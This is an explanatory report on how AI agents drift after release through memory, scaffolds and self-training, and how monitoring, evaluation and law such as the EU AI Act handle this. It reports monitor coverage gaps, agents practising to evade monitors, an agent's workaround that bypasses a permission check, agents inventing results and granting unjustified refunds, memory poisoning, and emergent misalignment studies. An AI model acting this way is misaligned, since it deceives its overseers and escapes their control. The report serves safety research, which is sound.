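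Anthropic's August 2026 risk report doesn't treat spread as a separate pathway either. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a guide to the report, lists eight pathways, the original six plus two about harm inside other AI companies and governments. According to the guide, Anthropic claims that misaligned behaviour is highly unlikely to appear in deployment if nothing similar appeared in training. Mallen disputes a similar claim. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic became less confident in a related claim in the report, about how easily severe misalignment could arise and go unnoticed.

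Much therefore depends on whether the company would notice a problem in time. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the August report on the company's monitoring. One monitor reads every response from the most common agent scaffolds, and another reads a quarter of the exchanges in which a coding agent might take a consequential action. For some other internal traffic, coverage is only 0.2%. If a harmful message passed through 300 exchanges of this traffic, the chance that a monitor would read at least one is 1 − 0.998^300, or about 45%. The monitor would then have to detect the problem, and a second filter, which removes false alarms, would have to pass the warning on.

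Speed also matters, because Section 5.5.3 relies on detection within days mainly for attacks that take days or whose damage the company can repair. The OpenAI agents went from a first message to a mass attack in less than three days. The August report describes a milder case at Anthropic. In a safety experiment, Claude was willing to improve existing methods for making a model misaligned but avoided inventing new ones. This may well have been ordinary caution, and it didn't spread between copies, but Anthropic took three days to discover it, through a manual review of the model's notebook.

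## How run-time changes compare with changes to the weights

Anthropic could find the behaviour in its safety experiment because the model kept a notebook that people could read. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and this is the main reason to think agents are safer when they improve through notes and tools than through changes to their weights. But far more people can change an agent's notes than its weights, and a new note can take effect in the next session.

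| | Run-time change | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | One note or message can be enough | Usually many training steps |
| Cost | Cheap to make, but may add to the cost of every request | Paid once, often with no extra cost per request |
| Who can make it | Anyone whose text reaches the context or the memory store | Anyone with the weights or access to a fine-tuning service |
| How far behaviour can move | A long way in some models, hardly at all in others | Further in principle, since nothing about the model stays fixed |
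| Whether people can read it | Usually, though its effects may not be obvious | No, though they can read the training data |
| Whether people can undo it | Easily, unless the agent has copied it elsewhere | Easily by restoring the old version, but not one lesson at a time |

### Speed, cost and access

A single event can change an agent with a memory. The customer service agent that Shao and colleagues tested began to hand out refunds after one refund earned a high rating. They also tracked the safety of two models over 200 steps of training on tasks the models wrote themselves, testing every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, which gives a developer more chances to notice the problem and stop training.

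The costs also fall at different times. Suppose fine-tuning costs F, an ordinary request costs c, and a run-time method multiplies the cost of each request by m. If both methods give the same improvement, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

F / ((m − 1)c)

requests. With invented prices of $9,000 for fine-tuning and one cent per request, a method that makes each request ten times as expensive is the cheaper choice for only 100,000 requests. A memory that adds 4% to the cost, as ReasoningBank did, stays cheaper for 22.5 million. So extra reasoning is expensive for a busy service, while memory is cheap for almost everyone.

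Changing a model's weights requires access to the weights or to a company's fine-tuning service. The company receives the whole training set at once and can filter it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that someone attacking an agent that learns as it works could feed it harmful material one item at a time, which is much harder to detect. This applies whether the agent learns through weight updates or through memory, but with memory the attacker may only need the agent to read a web page or an email.

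### Models that train themselves

Shao and colleagues tested whether a model becomes less cautious when it trains on harmless tasks that it creates itself. They studied Absolute Zero, a method in which one model writes coding problems and solves them, and a program runs the code to check the answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct solutions and for problems that are neither trivial nor impossible for it to solve. They compared four Qwen2.5 models before and after this training.

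| Model | HarmBench, safe answers | HEx-PHI, safe answers | SALAD-Bench, safe answers | RedCode-Gen, refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | Not tested |
| Base, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | Not tested |
| Coder, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coder, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

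All 14 rates fell. HarmBench has only 400 requests, so a drop of 4.5 points is 18 answers and could be partly luck. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000, and the drops of 6 to 9 points there are too large to be luck. The drop was largest for malicious code requests, where the smaller Coder model went from refusing 50 of 160 to one. None of these models was very cautious to start with, so the results may not carry over to a commercial model with thorough safety training.

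The four models gained between about 10 and 24 points on a standard set of maths problems, so a developer who watched only task performance would have been pleased.

The training data contained no harmful material that could explain the decline. To find the cause, Shao and colleagues fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the correct solutions that the smaller Coder model had produced. The copy's rate of safe answers on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, a much larger drop than reinforcement learning had caused. They suspect that training a model to do well at a task overwrites its safety training even when the task is harmless. This is a single comparison on one small model, but it fits earlier research they cite on fine-tuning with harmless data.

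They found a similar decline in AgentGen, a 70B Llama model trained on planning tasks it had generated, and in SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on tasks built around its recent failures. SEAgent completed 39.5% of the unsafe actions in a safety benchmark before this practice and 55.3% after it. On phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. When asked to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, SEAgent refused before training but began the task afterwards.

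Part of SEAgent's rise is probably due to greater competence. In the phishing example that Shao and colleagues publish, the untrained agent clicked on a text box, waited, and gave up without recognising the danger. Training roughly tripled its average success rate across five ordinary applications, so it would have finished more of the dangerous tasks too, even if it had become no less careful.

### The same benchmark, different changes

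Shao and colleagues tested memory, workflows and self-training with RedCode-Gen, the set of requests for malicious code, so the three can be roughly compared.

| What changed | Model | Refusal rate | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 31.3% → 0.6% | 98% |
| Weights | Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 32.5% → 5.0% | 85% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% → 5.6% | 85% |
| Memory | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3% → 11.9% | 74% |
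| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% → 54.4% | 45% |

Run-time changes did about as much damage as changes to the weights. The table can't show which is worse, because the models that trained themselves were far smaller than the others, and the model that was most cautious at the start appears only in the last row.

The two Qwen2.5-72B rows are the closest match, since the agent practised on the same set of programming problems both times. Shao and colleagues conclude that the model was more vulnerable to the workflow than to memory. Its attack success rate rose by 29 percentage points with the workflow and 22 with memory, but refusals fell by slightly more percentage points with memory, so which change looks worse depends on the measure.

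A proper comparison would need the experiment outlined at the start, which gives one copy of a model a memory and fine-tunes another copy on the same experience.

### Emergent misalignment from training and from examples

In emergent misalignment, a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly on unrelated questions. Researchers discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models to write insecure code. Later work produced a similar effect without changing the weights, by putting examples in the context.

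In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared run-time changes with changes to the weights in four open models of 27 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code. They prompted an unmodified version with either eight examples of evil answers or an instruction to be evil. In all three conditions, the models then answered 2,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and GPT-5.4 scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly evil).

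| Method | Average evil score | Average correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| Eight evil examples in the context | 17.5 | +0.43 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |

Fine-tuning did more harm than the eight examples but much less than the instruction, which is also a run-time change and takes seconds to write. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the content, because the fine-tuning data was insecure code and the examples were evil answers to general questions.

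The last column concerns where the harm appears. Li and colleagues recorded the original model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading, for each prompt. The distance of a prompt x from the training data is

1 − cos(h(x), μ),

where h(x) is the activation for x and μ is the average activation over the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts close to the training data drew the worst answers. The two run-time methods showed no consistent pattern of this kind. With the instruction to be evil, the correlation was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another, so the average of −0.08 hides large differences.

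If this holds up, people can partly predict the damage from a known training set before anyone trains on it, even though nobody can read the resulting weights. One reason for caution is that the judge's scores correlated only moderately with those of human annotators, at about 0.6.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how they presented harmful text without changing the text itself or the model's weights. They presented sets of eight reckless answers about money or extreme sports either as examples of how the assistant responds or as excerpts from documents. They then put 64 other questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

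When the text appeared in documents, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned. Presenting the same text as examples raised the rate by 30 percentage points with the financial advice and by 32 with the sports advice. The gap was almost as large on 35 questions unrelated to either topic. One user in the test felt isolated after moving abroad, and the model recommended cutting off their social support to force them to adapt.

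For the text to cause misaligned answers, the model had to treat it as behaviour to continue. When Liu and colleagues told the model to carry on in the style of the financial documents, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68%. The same instruction with sensible documents produced none. On Grok 4.1, the source of the text also mattered. When told to continue, the model gave misaligned answers 35% of the time if the harmful financial answers were in its own earlier turns, but less than 2% of the time if a tool had returned them.

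Liu and colleagues found that bad examples in the context had no effect on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or Qwen3.5. Yet a Qwen3.5 model was among the four that Li and colleagues made harmful by fine-tuning, which suggests that training can make a model harmful even when bad examples in its context do not. This is only weak evidence, because the two teams used different harmful material. It fits the general expectation that training can change a model's behavior more than context can, since fixed weights limit how a model responds to any text.

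A run-time effect may also be easy to cancel. Liu and colleagues wrote prompts that made Gemini give misaligned answers to 40% to 56% of questions, then added a system message (standing instructions from the developer) that marked the harmful block as untrusted evidence. The rate fell to zero in all four tests, each with 105 answers. With samples this small, the true rate could still be about 3%, and they didn't test attacks designed to get past the message.

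### The case for changes in text

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued in January 2026 that run-time changes and weight changes need very different repairs. Someone can delete a harmful document that a system retrieves, but removing harmful patterns from the weights means altering the model's parameters without breaking anything else. The Initiative compares this to brain surgery and says nobody can do it reliably. Safety training and skills share the same weights, so learning a new skill can overwrite the training that made the model refuse. The self-training results are consistent with this explanation.

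*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a similar case with two distinctions. An update is legible if people can read what the system learned. It is bounded if the system can't drift arbitrarily far from the version the developer tested. According to the essay, nearly all the risks of learning after release are much worse when updates are neither legible nor bounded. It generally favours storing what an agent learns as text, because a filter can then check what the agent kept as well as what it saw, and a developer can remove memories from an agent that has drifted too far.

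According to the essay, text may not always be enough, since very hard research may require changes to the weights, as Byrnes argues. The essay also predicts that companies will keep agents that can change without limit mostly in-house and release tested snapshots of them. Competition could upset that arrangement, particularly if someone openly releases such an agent and it turns out to be much more capable.

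Being bounded and being legible are separate properties, and text guarantees neither. A limit on the length of a memory file is a poor limit on behaviour, since Liu and colleagues changed almost a third of Gemini's answers with eight short examples. A useful bound would apply to the behaviour itself. For a fixed set of test requests, let H(z) be the share that the system handles unsafely in state z, and let z₀ be the state that evaluators tested. A developer could require

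H(z) − H(z₀) ≤ δ

for some small δ, and retest the system whenever an update might have broken the limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds of this general kind, along with logs of what each system learns and a separation between parts that learn and parts that hold the safety behaviour. It describes all of them as undeveloped.

### Too much to read, and too little to find

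People can read plain-text memory only in small amounts. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a model that writes 1,000 tokens of memories after each of ten daily tasks. A thousand copies would write 10 million tokens a day, or about 7.5 million words, which would take one person 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

Other models will therefore have to do most of the reading. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* warns that a model used as a monitor must stay separate from the agent it monitors. An agent that learns from the monitor's verdicts is in effect practising how to evade it.

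Reading everything would still miss some problems, because harmless text can have harmful effects. Shao and colleagues gave two agents a memory of about 1,300 plans from ordinary research tasks, then gave them 30 tasks that needed a tool the researchers had disabled. Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 63.3% of the tasks without the memory and 73.3% with it. GPT-4.1 went from 60% to 70%. Each increase is only three tasks, so the effect may not be real. If it is real, a reviewer could have read every plan without finding one worth deleting. Reading the data that Absolute Zero generated would have been no more help in predicting how the weights changed.

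In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues draw a more practical distinction, between permission to store something and authority to influence a decision. A system could then keep a document without treating it as an instruction. The experiments on Gemini suggest how much this might help, since the same harmful advice had almost no effect when presented as evidence but a strong effect when presented as an example. A scaffold loses this protection if it merges tool results, documents and the agent's own past answers into one block of text.

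A system can also store memories as a model's internal activations, rather than as text, and load them later. ReasoningBank uses vectors, but only to find lessons, which it stores in plain language. Saved activations may be easier to interpret than the rest of the model if each one corresponds to a particular passage. At worst, an agent could read and write such memories without producing any words. A monitor that relies on reading the agent's reasoning would then detect nothing, and the memory store would lose its main advantage over weights, which is that people can read it.

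### What deleting a memory leaves behind

A developer who has kept a copy of the old weights or the old memory store can restore it exactly. But removing one bad lesson while keeping a month of good ones is easier with a memory store. Deleting the entry is enough if its effects haven't spread, whereas there is no reliable way to remove a single lesson from weights.

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a run-time change can spread to the weights. A coding agent discovers a workaround that bypasses a permission check. It saves the workaround as a skill, scores well with it, and reuses it in later workflows. The developer then trains a new model on those workflows. The workaround now exists in several places, including the original skill and the new model's weights.

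Chen and colleagues point out that it is much harder to prove that a repair works than that an attack does, because an attacker needs only one working path, while whoever makes the repair has to check every place from which the bad lesson could return. Blocking a harmful action may leave its cause in the store. To check whether the cause is gone, testers would have to let the agent resume learning and see whether the behaviour comes back. Chen and colleagues found little evidence of this kind in the 683 papers they reviewed.

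Text is also easier to transfer than weights. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while half a million tokens of notes take up about two megabytes, small enough to attach to an email. A memory file can also work in more than one model. Yu and colleagues developed a shop assistant's memory with one model, and the same memory helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

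### Safeguards that researchers have measured

Shao and colleagues tried a remedy for each kind of change they studied. They gave the model that had trained itself a short round of safety training on 1,000 pairs of answers, with the better answer in each pair marked. For memory and the workflow, they only added the short cautionary instructions described earlier.

| Change and measure | Before the change | After it | With the remedy | Share of the damage undone |
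|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training: safe answers, HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% | 72% |
| Coding memory: refusals, RedCode-Gen | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% | 28% |
| Coding memory: attack success, RedCode-Gen | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% | 38% |
| Memory of rated actions: unsafe answers | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% | 28% |
| Workflow: attack success, RedCode-Gen | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% | 20% |

The remedy for the weights had the least damage to repair, which may explain why it worked best even if weights are harder to fix. It recovered 13 of the 18 safe answers that the model had lost on HarmBench, but Shao and colleagues didn't report trying it on the Coder models, which had lost almost all of their refusals. It also required extra computing power, outside data and human supervision, whereas an instruction needs almost no extra resources. The coding agent fixed 60% of 50 software faults both with and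 without the warning about its memories, though a test that small would not detect a modest loss.

None of the remedies restored the original level of safety. The instructions also depend on someone knowing where the problem is, and the unsafe step in the workflow didn't exist until the search created it.

Review before storing has a larger measured effect. As described earlier, an instruction to assess each software project first raised refusals of poisoned projects to almost 70% in two models. The improvement was noticeably smaller in Qwen2.5-72B, perhaps because it is worse at analysing code. If each poisoned project had an independent 31% chance of getting through, an attacker who submitted three would succeed about two times in three. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers suggest an automatic scan for security flaws and a second check at each reuse, but they tested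 neither. (Storing refusals also helps, at the price of some harmless requests.)

Testing changes before accepting them requires few resources, at least for scaffolds. Shah and Kathrotia's agent used far fewer tokens with such tests than without them, and did almost as well. But the tests measured usefulness, so an edit that removed a safeguard could have passed.

Adding harmful requests to the acceptance test would close part of that gap, as long as the developer compares each new version with the original and not just with the version before it. Suppose the test can't detect a rise of less than two percentage points in how often the system complies with harmful requests. Ten updates could each add just under two points and pass a comparison with the previous version, and the final system's compliance rate would be almost 20 points higher than that of the system evaluators approved.

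Limits on what an agent can edit prevent it from changing whatever they cover. When Lin and colleagues made the scoring program read-only, their agent couldn't alter it. The same method could protect a confirmation step or a list of forbidden commands, but it can't protect a model's judgement about which requests to refuse, because anything in the context can affect that judgement.

Rollback is the least studied of these safeguards. Lin and colleagues' loop reversed scaffold edits that hadn't helped, again as measured by task scores. Shao and colleagues recommend tamper-proof logs of every change, saved versions marked as safe, and a tested way to return to them, but they didn't measure how well this works. Gong and colleagues describe a memory system called MemTX, which records where each entry came from and what depends on it. This record should make it possible to delete a bad lesson and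 everything derived from it. Weight updates could be reversible as well. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests holding back each update until a monitor has approved the output the model would learn from.

All these measurements come from benchmarks and small simulations. None shows how a safeguard performs over months in a product with millions of users, where memory differs from user to user and false alarms annoy people.

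Even a rollback that works perfectly removes useful improvements along with the harmful changes. The memory that eliminated almost half of Qwen3-Coder-480B's refusals also raised its success on those 50 software faults from 46% to 60%. Wiping it would restore the refusals but lose the seven extra repairs, and a company that sells a coding agent would notice the lost repairs first.

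## Safety tests and rules built for a fixed system

Safety testing, and much of the law that relies on it, assumes that a system stays the same as the version evaluators tested. An agent's memory can change how it behaves after testing, and wiping that memory returns the agent to the tested version.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a process in which a developer gives a model, M, to a government institute for testing. The institute reports on M's capabilities and risks, and the developer then releases M. The report stays accurate as long as people use the same M.

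Even with fixed weights, those tests cover only the starting state z₀. The results apply to later users only if the system's state z is still close to z₀ or the difference has little effect on behaviour.

### How the system in use comes to differ

Evaluators can prepare for a larger token budget more easily than for other changes, because they can also buy more tokens. But they have to decide when to stop, and if a model is still improving when the test budget runs out, its score is only a lower bound on its capability. AISI's estimates of the most advanced models' cyberattack capabilities grew sevenfold when the budget grew twentyfold.

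A better scaffold is harder to prepare for because it may not exist yet. Evaluators can test with the best scaffold available at release, but other people will keep writing new ones while the model is in use. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 36 points higher with one scaffold than with another at its highest reasoning setting.

Accumulated state is the hardest to test because it depends on what happens to each copy. If ten million people use an assistant with a memory, they soon have ten million slightly different systems, none of which evaluators have tested. A system's behavior can also change without anyone deliberately changing it. The customer service agent that learned to hand out refunds had behaved safely for 60 rounds.

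Documentation goes out of date in the same way. The Initiative points out that a model card, a developer's description of a model's abilities and limits, covers the model only at a single moment. It was writing about models whose weights keep changing, but memory creates the same problem. A dated model name identifies only the weights, so two customers may accurately report opposite behaviour from the same version.

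Safeguards that run after release can have the same problem. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that developers calibrate their monitors on tests of the original system. A monitor tuned to that system's reasoning may raise false alarms about tasks the system has since learned to do properly, or miss kinds of failure that didn't exist at release.

### Mapping and forecasting behaviour

Ideally, evaluators would retest a system after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when each user's copy is constantly changing. They propose instead evaluating trajectories, the paths a system's behaviour takes as it gains experience.

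A system's full state is too large to compare with another's, so a behavioural profile summarises it, much as psychologists describe people by their traits rather than their life histories. The profile covers capabilities, or what the system can do, and propensities, or how it tends to behave, such as how readily it refuses or how honest it is. It leaves out stored facts and available tools, which matter mainly in particular situations.

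Before release, evaluators would map the profiles the system can reach. They would also estimate how likely ordinary use is to lead to a bad profile and how easily an attacker could push the system into one. After release, they would forecast which profile a particular copy is heading toward, ideally early enough to intervene.

Both depend on a sandbox in which many copies of the system go through long histories in parallel. Some histories follow a script. In others, simulated users react to the system's answers, or the system chooses its own next task. At regular intervals, the sandbox switches off learning and runs a fixed set of tests. Otherwise the system could learn from the tests, a danger of continuous evaluation that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raises.

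Evaluators then train a monitor on the histories. Each training example pairs a state and the inputs that followed it with the profile they measured afterwards. For the refund agent, for example, evaluators might simulate 1,000 shops, test each shop's copy of the agent after every ten customers, and train the monitor to predict from a copy's memory whether its next test will show unjustified refunds. A good monitor would also output the uncertainty of its forecast.

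Pacchiardi and colleagues expect the map to matter most for accidental drift and the forecasts for attacks. They cite one working example of forecasting, a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context. This method covers only change within a session, and nobody has shown that it works for months of accumulated memory. Their proposal includes no experiments.

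### The limits of a forecast

Forecasting works only if similar states lead to similar behaviour. In a chaotic system they don't. A small difference d₀ between two states grows roughly as

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt),

where λ is a positive number called the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecast becomes useless once the difference reaches D, it lasts for a time of ln(D/d₀)/λ. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends this by only ln(10)/λ. Suppose differences double in every session. Then the tenfold improvement in measurement buys about 3.3 more sessions of useful forecasting. Weather forecasters face the same limit even though they know the equations that govern the atmosphere.

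Pacchiardi and colleagues think memory systems could behave like this because the operations that manage memory are complicated and nonlinear, but they don't claim to have observed it.

They also worry that a system may have several attractors, or regions of states where it tends to settle. What an agent has stored affects what it retrieves, which affects what it stores next, so a habit can reinforce itself. Even if every history tested in the sandbox settles into harmless behaviour, some rare series of events might lead elsewhere. After 1,000 harmless histories, the true rate of harmful ones could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 30,000 harmful copies among ten million users. Attackers make this worse by searching for the rare series.

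More simulation can reveal either problem but can't rule it out. A single pair of diverging histories demonstrates sensitivity, but proving its absence would require a guarantee about every state the system could reach.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems that are easier to evaluate. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together when they receive the same experience:

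‖U(z) − U(z′)‖ ≤ k‖z − z′‖, with k < 1.

After t updates, the difference is at most k^t times its original size, so small errors in a forecast fade instead of growing. But the effects of old lessons fade too. With k = 0.9, after 50 updates, an agent that once learned something and one that didn't differ by less than 1% of their original difference. Making the whole memory contractive would therefore defeat much of its purpose, although contraction might be useful in the parts of a system that affect safety.

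A developer could also limit a system's accumulated experience to what a monitor can forecast from, or pause and reverse its learning when the forecasts become unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that some critics think no general-purpose system can avoid both obstacles, but reply that finding out requires experiments on today's systems. Mallen's doubt that evaluators can recreate months of real memory in advance also applies to the sandbox.

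The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests monitoring what happens inside the model. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produce refusals, they could check those features after each update instead of trying thousands of harmful requests. With fixed weights the features can't disappear, but text in the context might keep them from activating, so the check would have to run with the user's memory loaded. The Initiative calls this a research gap because current methods for studying a model's internals assume that the model doesn't change.

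### Elicitation, margins and retesting

Developers already try to bring out a model's best performance before release. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, both updated in 2026, and OpenAI's from 2025. They find that such frameworks already provide for tests with strong scaffolds, but they criticize the timing. New assessments are prompted mostly by events in training, such as the end of a training stage or a jump in effective compute, so a large improvement in a scaffold between those events may not prompt one. They add that the frameworks treat gains from scaffolds as an open problem.

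A developer can allow for such gains with a safety margin. Let c be the capability measured in tests, g the largest run-time gain that the developer expects before the next assessment, and D the level at which the system would need stronger safeguards. The developer then needs

c + g ≤ D.

Gains in time horizon are multiplicative, so the safety margin should be a ratio. Suppose the level of concern is a time horizon of eight hours on cyber tasks. If a larger budget can multiply the horizon by seven, as it did in AISI's tests, a model tested only at the small budget would have to score below about 69 minutes to stay under that level. Testing at the larger budget measures this gain directly, so the margin only has to cover gains from future scaffolds and memory.

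The size of g also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit budgets and withdraw a risky feature. Once it publishes the weights, it can do neither, so it needs a margin large enough to cover anything other people build in the following years.

Developers and testers seem to recognise these gains without fully measuring them. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report lists an untried scaffold as a source of remaining risk, and AISI runs cyber tests with far more tokens than it uses for its trend line. Linking reassessment to performance would help. For example, a developer could agree to retest a model whenever a publicly available scaffold beats the one originally tested by a set amount, even without further training.

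### Counting training compute

Many lawmakers also use training compute to decide which models deserve attention. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic, or large-scale, risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A United States executive order, now revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

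The count used for regulatory thresholds includes only the computation that goes into making a model. Running the finished model adds nothing to the count, however much computation it uses, and neither does a new scaffold or a growing memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European and American thresholds with emerging British rules and found that none of them imposes duties based on run-time computation.

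*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) develops the argument of Ord's earlier Forethought essay. It gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. With 10,000 times as much inference compute, the model might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the threshold.

That example fits the exchange rate Ord cites, where a tenfold increase in inference compute equals the effect of a threefold to tenfold increase in training compute. Four tenfold increases would equal the effect of 81 to 10,000 times the training compute, and his example needs 1,000. The upper part of that range may be out of reach, since gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. But matching a model at the European threshold takes only a tenfold gain, which at the same rate would require 10 to about 125 times as much inference compute. Ord expects people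 to use such large multiples first on a small number of important tasks.

Regulators could close some other gaps by extending the compute count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposed adding fine-tuning to the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. It also proposed adjusting the count for developers who reuse an existing model, which can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. Developers do this fine-tuning and reuse before release and can measure both.

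*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference compute as well, but it is unclear which number to add. The total across all users would mostly measure popularity. A chatbot that helps millions of children with their homework would soon pass the European threshold, while a single dangerous run would barely add to the total. A model performs approximately two operations per weight for each token, so one run of 50 million tokens on a model with 100 billion weights takes about 10^19 FLOP (ignoring the extra compute for long contexts), which is a millionth of the threshold. The largest amount of compute allotted to one task would measure capability better, but users choose that amount after the release.

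### Inference during use and inference during training

According to Ord's analysis, if people mostly use the extra inference compute during deployment, powerful systems will be expensive to run. With a hundred times more compute per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The first systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers do, which would give policymakers a chance to see the systems demonstrated before they transform the economy.

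Developers can also train the next model on outputs that the current one produces with extra inference compute. Ord points out that this inference compute counts as training compute. The compute used to answer a customer's question, however, doesn't count toward the training total unless a developer also trains on the answer.

He illustrates the process with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. In each cycle, the program played 25,000 games against itself, using a search through possible moves to strengthen its play. DeepMind then trained the neural network to predict the moves that the search had chosen. After 40 days, the same network had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players had ratings in the low 3,000s. An evaluator who tested the network only without search would have judged it to be as good as a strong professional, although no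 human could beat the full system.

Nobody knows whether language models can improve through so many cycles, and Ord lists several ways the process could stall. If the process worked, a company could make its internal models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Ord argues that the European threshold leads to oversight only when the company puts a model on the European market. But Ansari cites a legal analysis in which the Act also applies to systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions. Even on that view, regulators would have to work out how to supervise run-time computation inside the company. Ord recommends making companies disclose what their systems can do now and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

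### Gaps in budgets, tests and records

*The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, 2026) divides the regulatory problem into three gaps. One is threshold decoupling, in which a developer takes a model trained with less compute than the regulatory threshold and uses heavy inference compute to reach frontier performance, avoiding the extra scrutiny that applies above the threshold. The paper's example is DeepSeek-R1, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, around a third of the European threshold, and matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

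This is good evidence that training compute can be a poor guide to capability. It is weaker evidence about run-time change alone, because the reinforcement learning DeepSeek used to make the model reason also changed its weights.

Caparelli Piochi calls the problem with fixed test budgets "evaluation staleness." The remaining gap, reasoning opacity, concerns the text a model produces before it answers. Some companies hide that text from outside auditors, and even when auditors can read it, it doesn't always reflect what led the model to its answer. Auditors may therefore have little evidence of why a model behaved differently with a larger budget.

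Agents combine all these problems. Caparelli Piochi imagines a cyber agent built on a model that is below the threshold and, at an ordinary budget, scores below the level testers consider dangerous. With code tools and web access, the agent can repeatedly look for weaknesses, try attacks and read about newly disclosed flaws.

The proposed reforms would require companies to declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can choose, test dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep full reasoning logs for high-risk uses. None of these needs a research breakthrough. But the declared budget covers a single call to the model, and Caparelli Piochi notes that an agent may make hundreds of calls for one task. A limit per task would be more informative, though a customer could evade it by splitting the task between accounts. For models with published weights, the company can only disclose what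 it knows, since it no longer controls the servers they run on.

### Learning after sale under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers learning after sale more directly than a compute threshold does. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act's detailed rules on change apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions or medical devices. The company providing such a system must ensure that it passes a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification".

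A change counts as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The definition refers to changes to the system and doesn't mention weights. Recital 128, an explanatory passage of the Act, gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. A rewritten scaffold could therefore qualify even if the model inside it is unchanged.

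As worded on myctrl.tools, *Article 43.4* makes an exception for systems that "continue to learn". A change to such a system or its performance is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the original assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

An open-ended memory seems hard to fit within this exception. A provider can determine in advance that an agent will save lessons, but not what those lessons will be or how they will affect its behaviour. The provider might be able to set limits instead, such as the kinds of information the agent may store and the largest acceptable rise in unsafe answers on a fixed test. Regulators could reasonably treat changes within those limits as planned, but the text is unclear on this point.

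*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, discusses several difficult cases. In one, a retailer uses an approved system to rank job applicants. The personnel department adjusts the scoring and lowers the shortlist cut-off, using controls the vendor supplied. The code and training data stay the same, but the risk to applicants may change.

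Another case involves a hospital with four connected systems. One estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses and to decide when to raise an alarm. The vendor updates the first system as planned, so the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the new scores may fall outside the range on which the other systems were tested, and an unchanged ward monitor may start to miss patients who are getting worse. Agents that share a memory could have the same problem, because assessing each one separately doesn't cover what they do together.

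Some of the Act's other duties fit run-time change better. For high-risk systems that keep learning, the European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent that reads its own mistaken notes fits that description fairly well. The Act also requires providers to collect experience from use and correct problems, and the European Commission's *Recital 155* links this monitoring to systems that continue to learn.

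Most of this has not yet taken effect. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* reports that the date for high-risk systems built into other products is now 2 August 2028.

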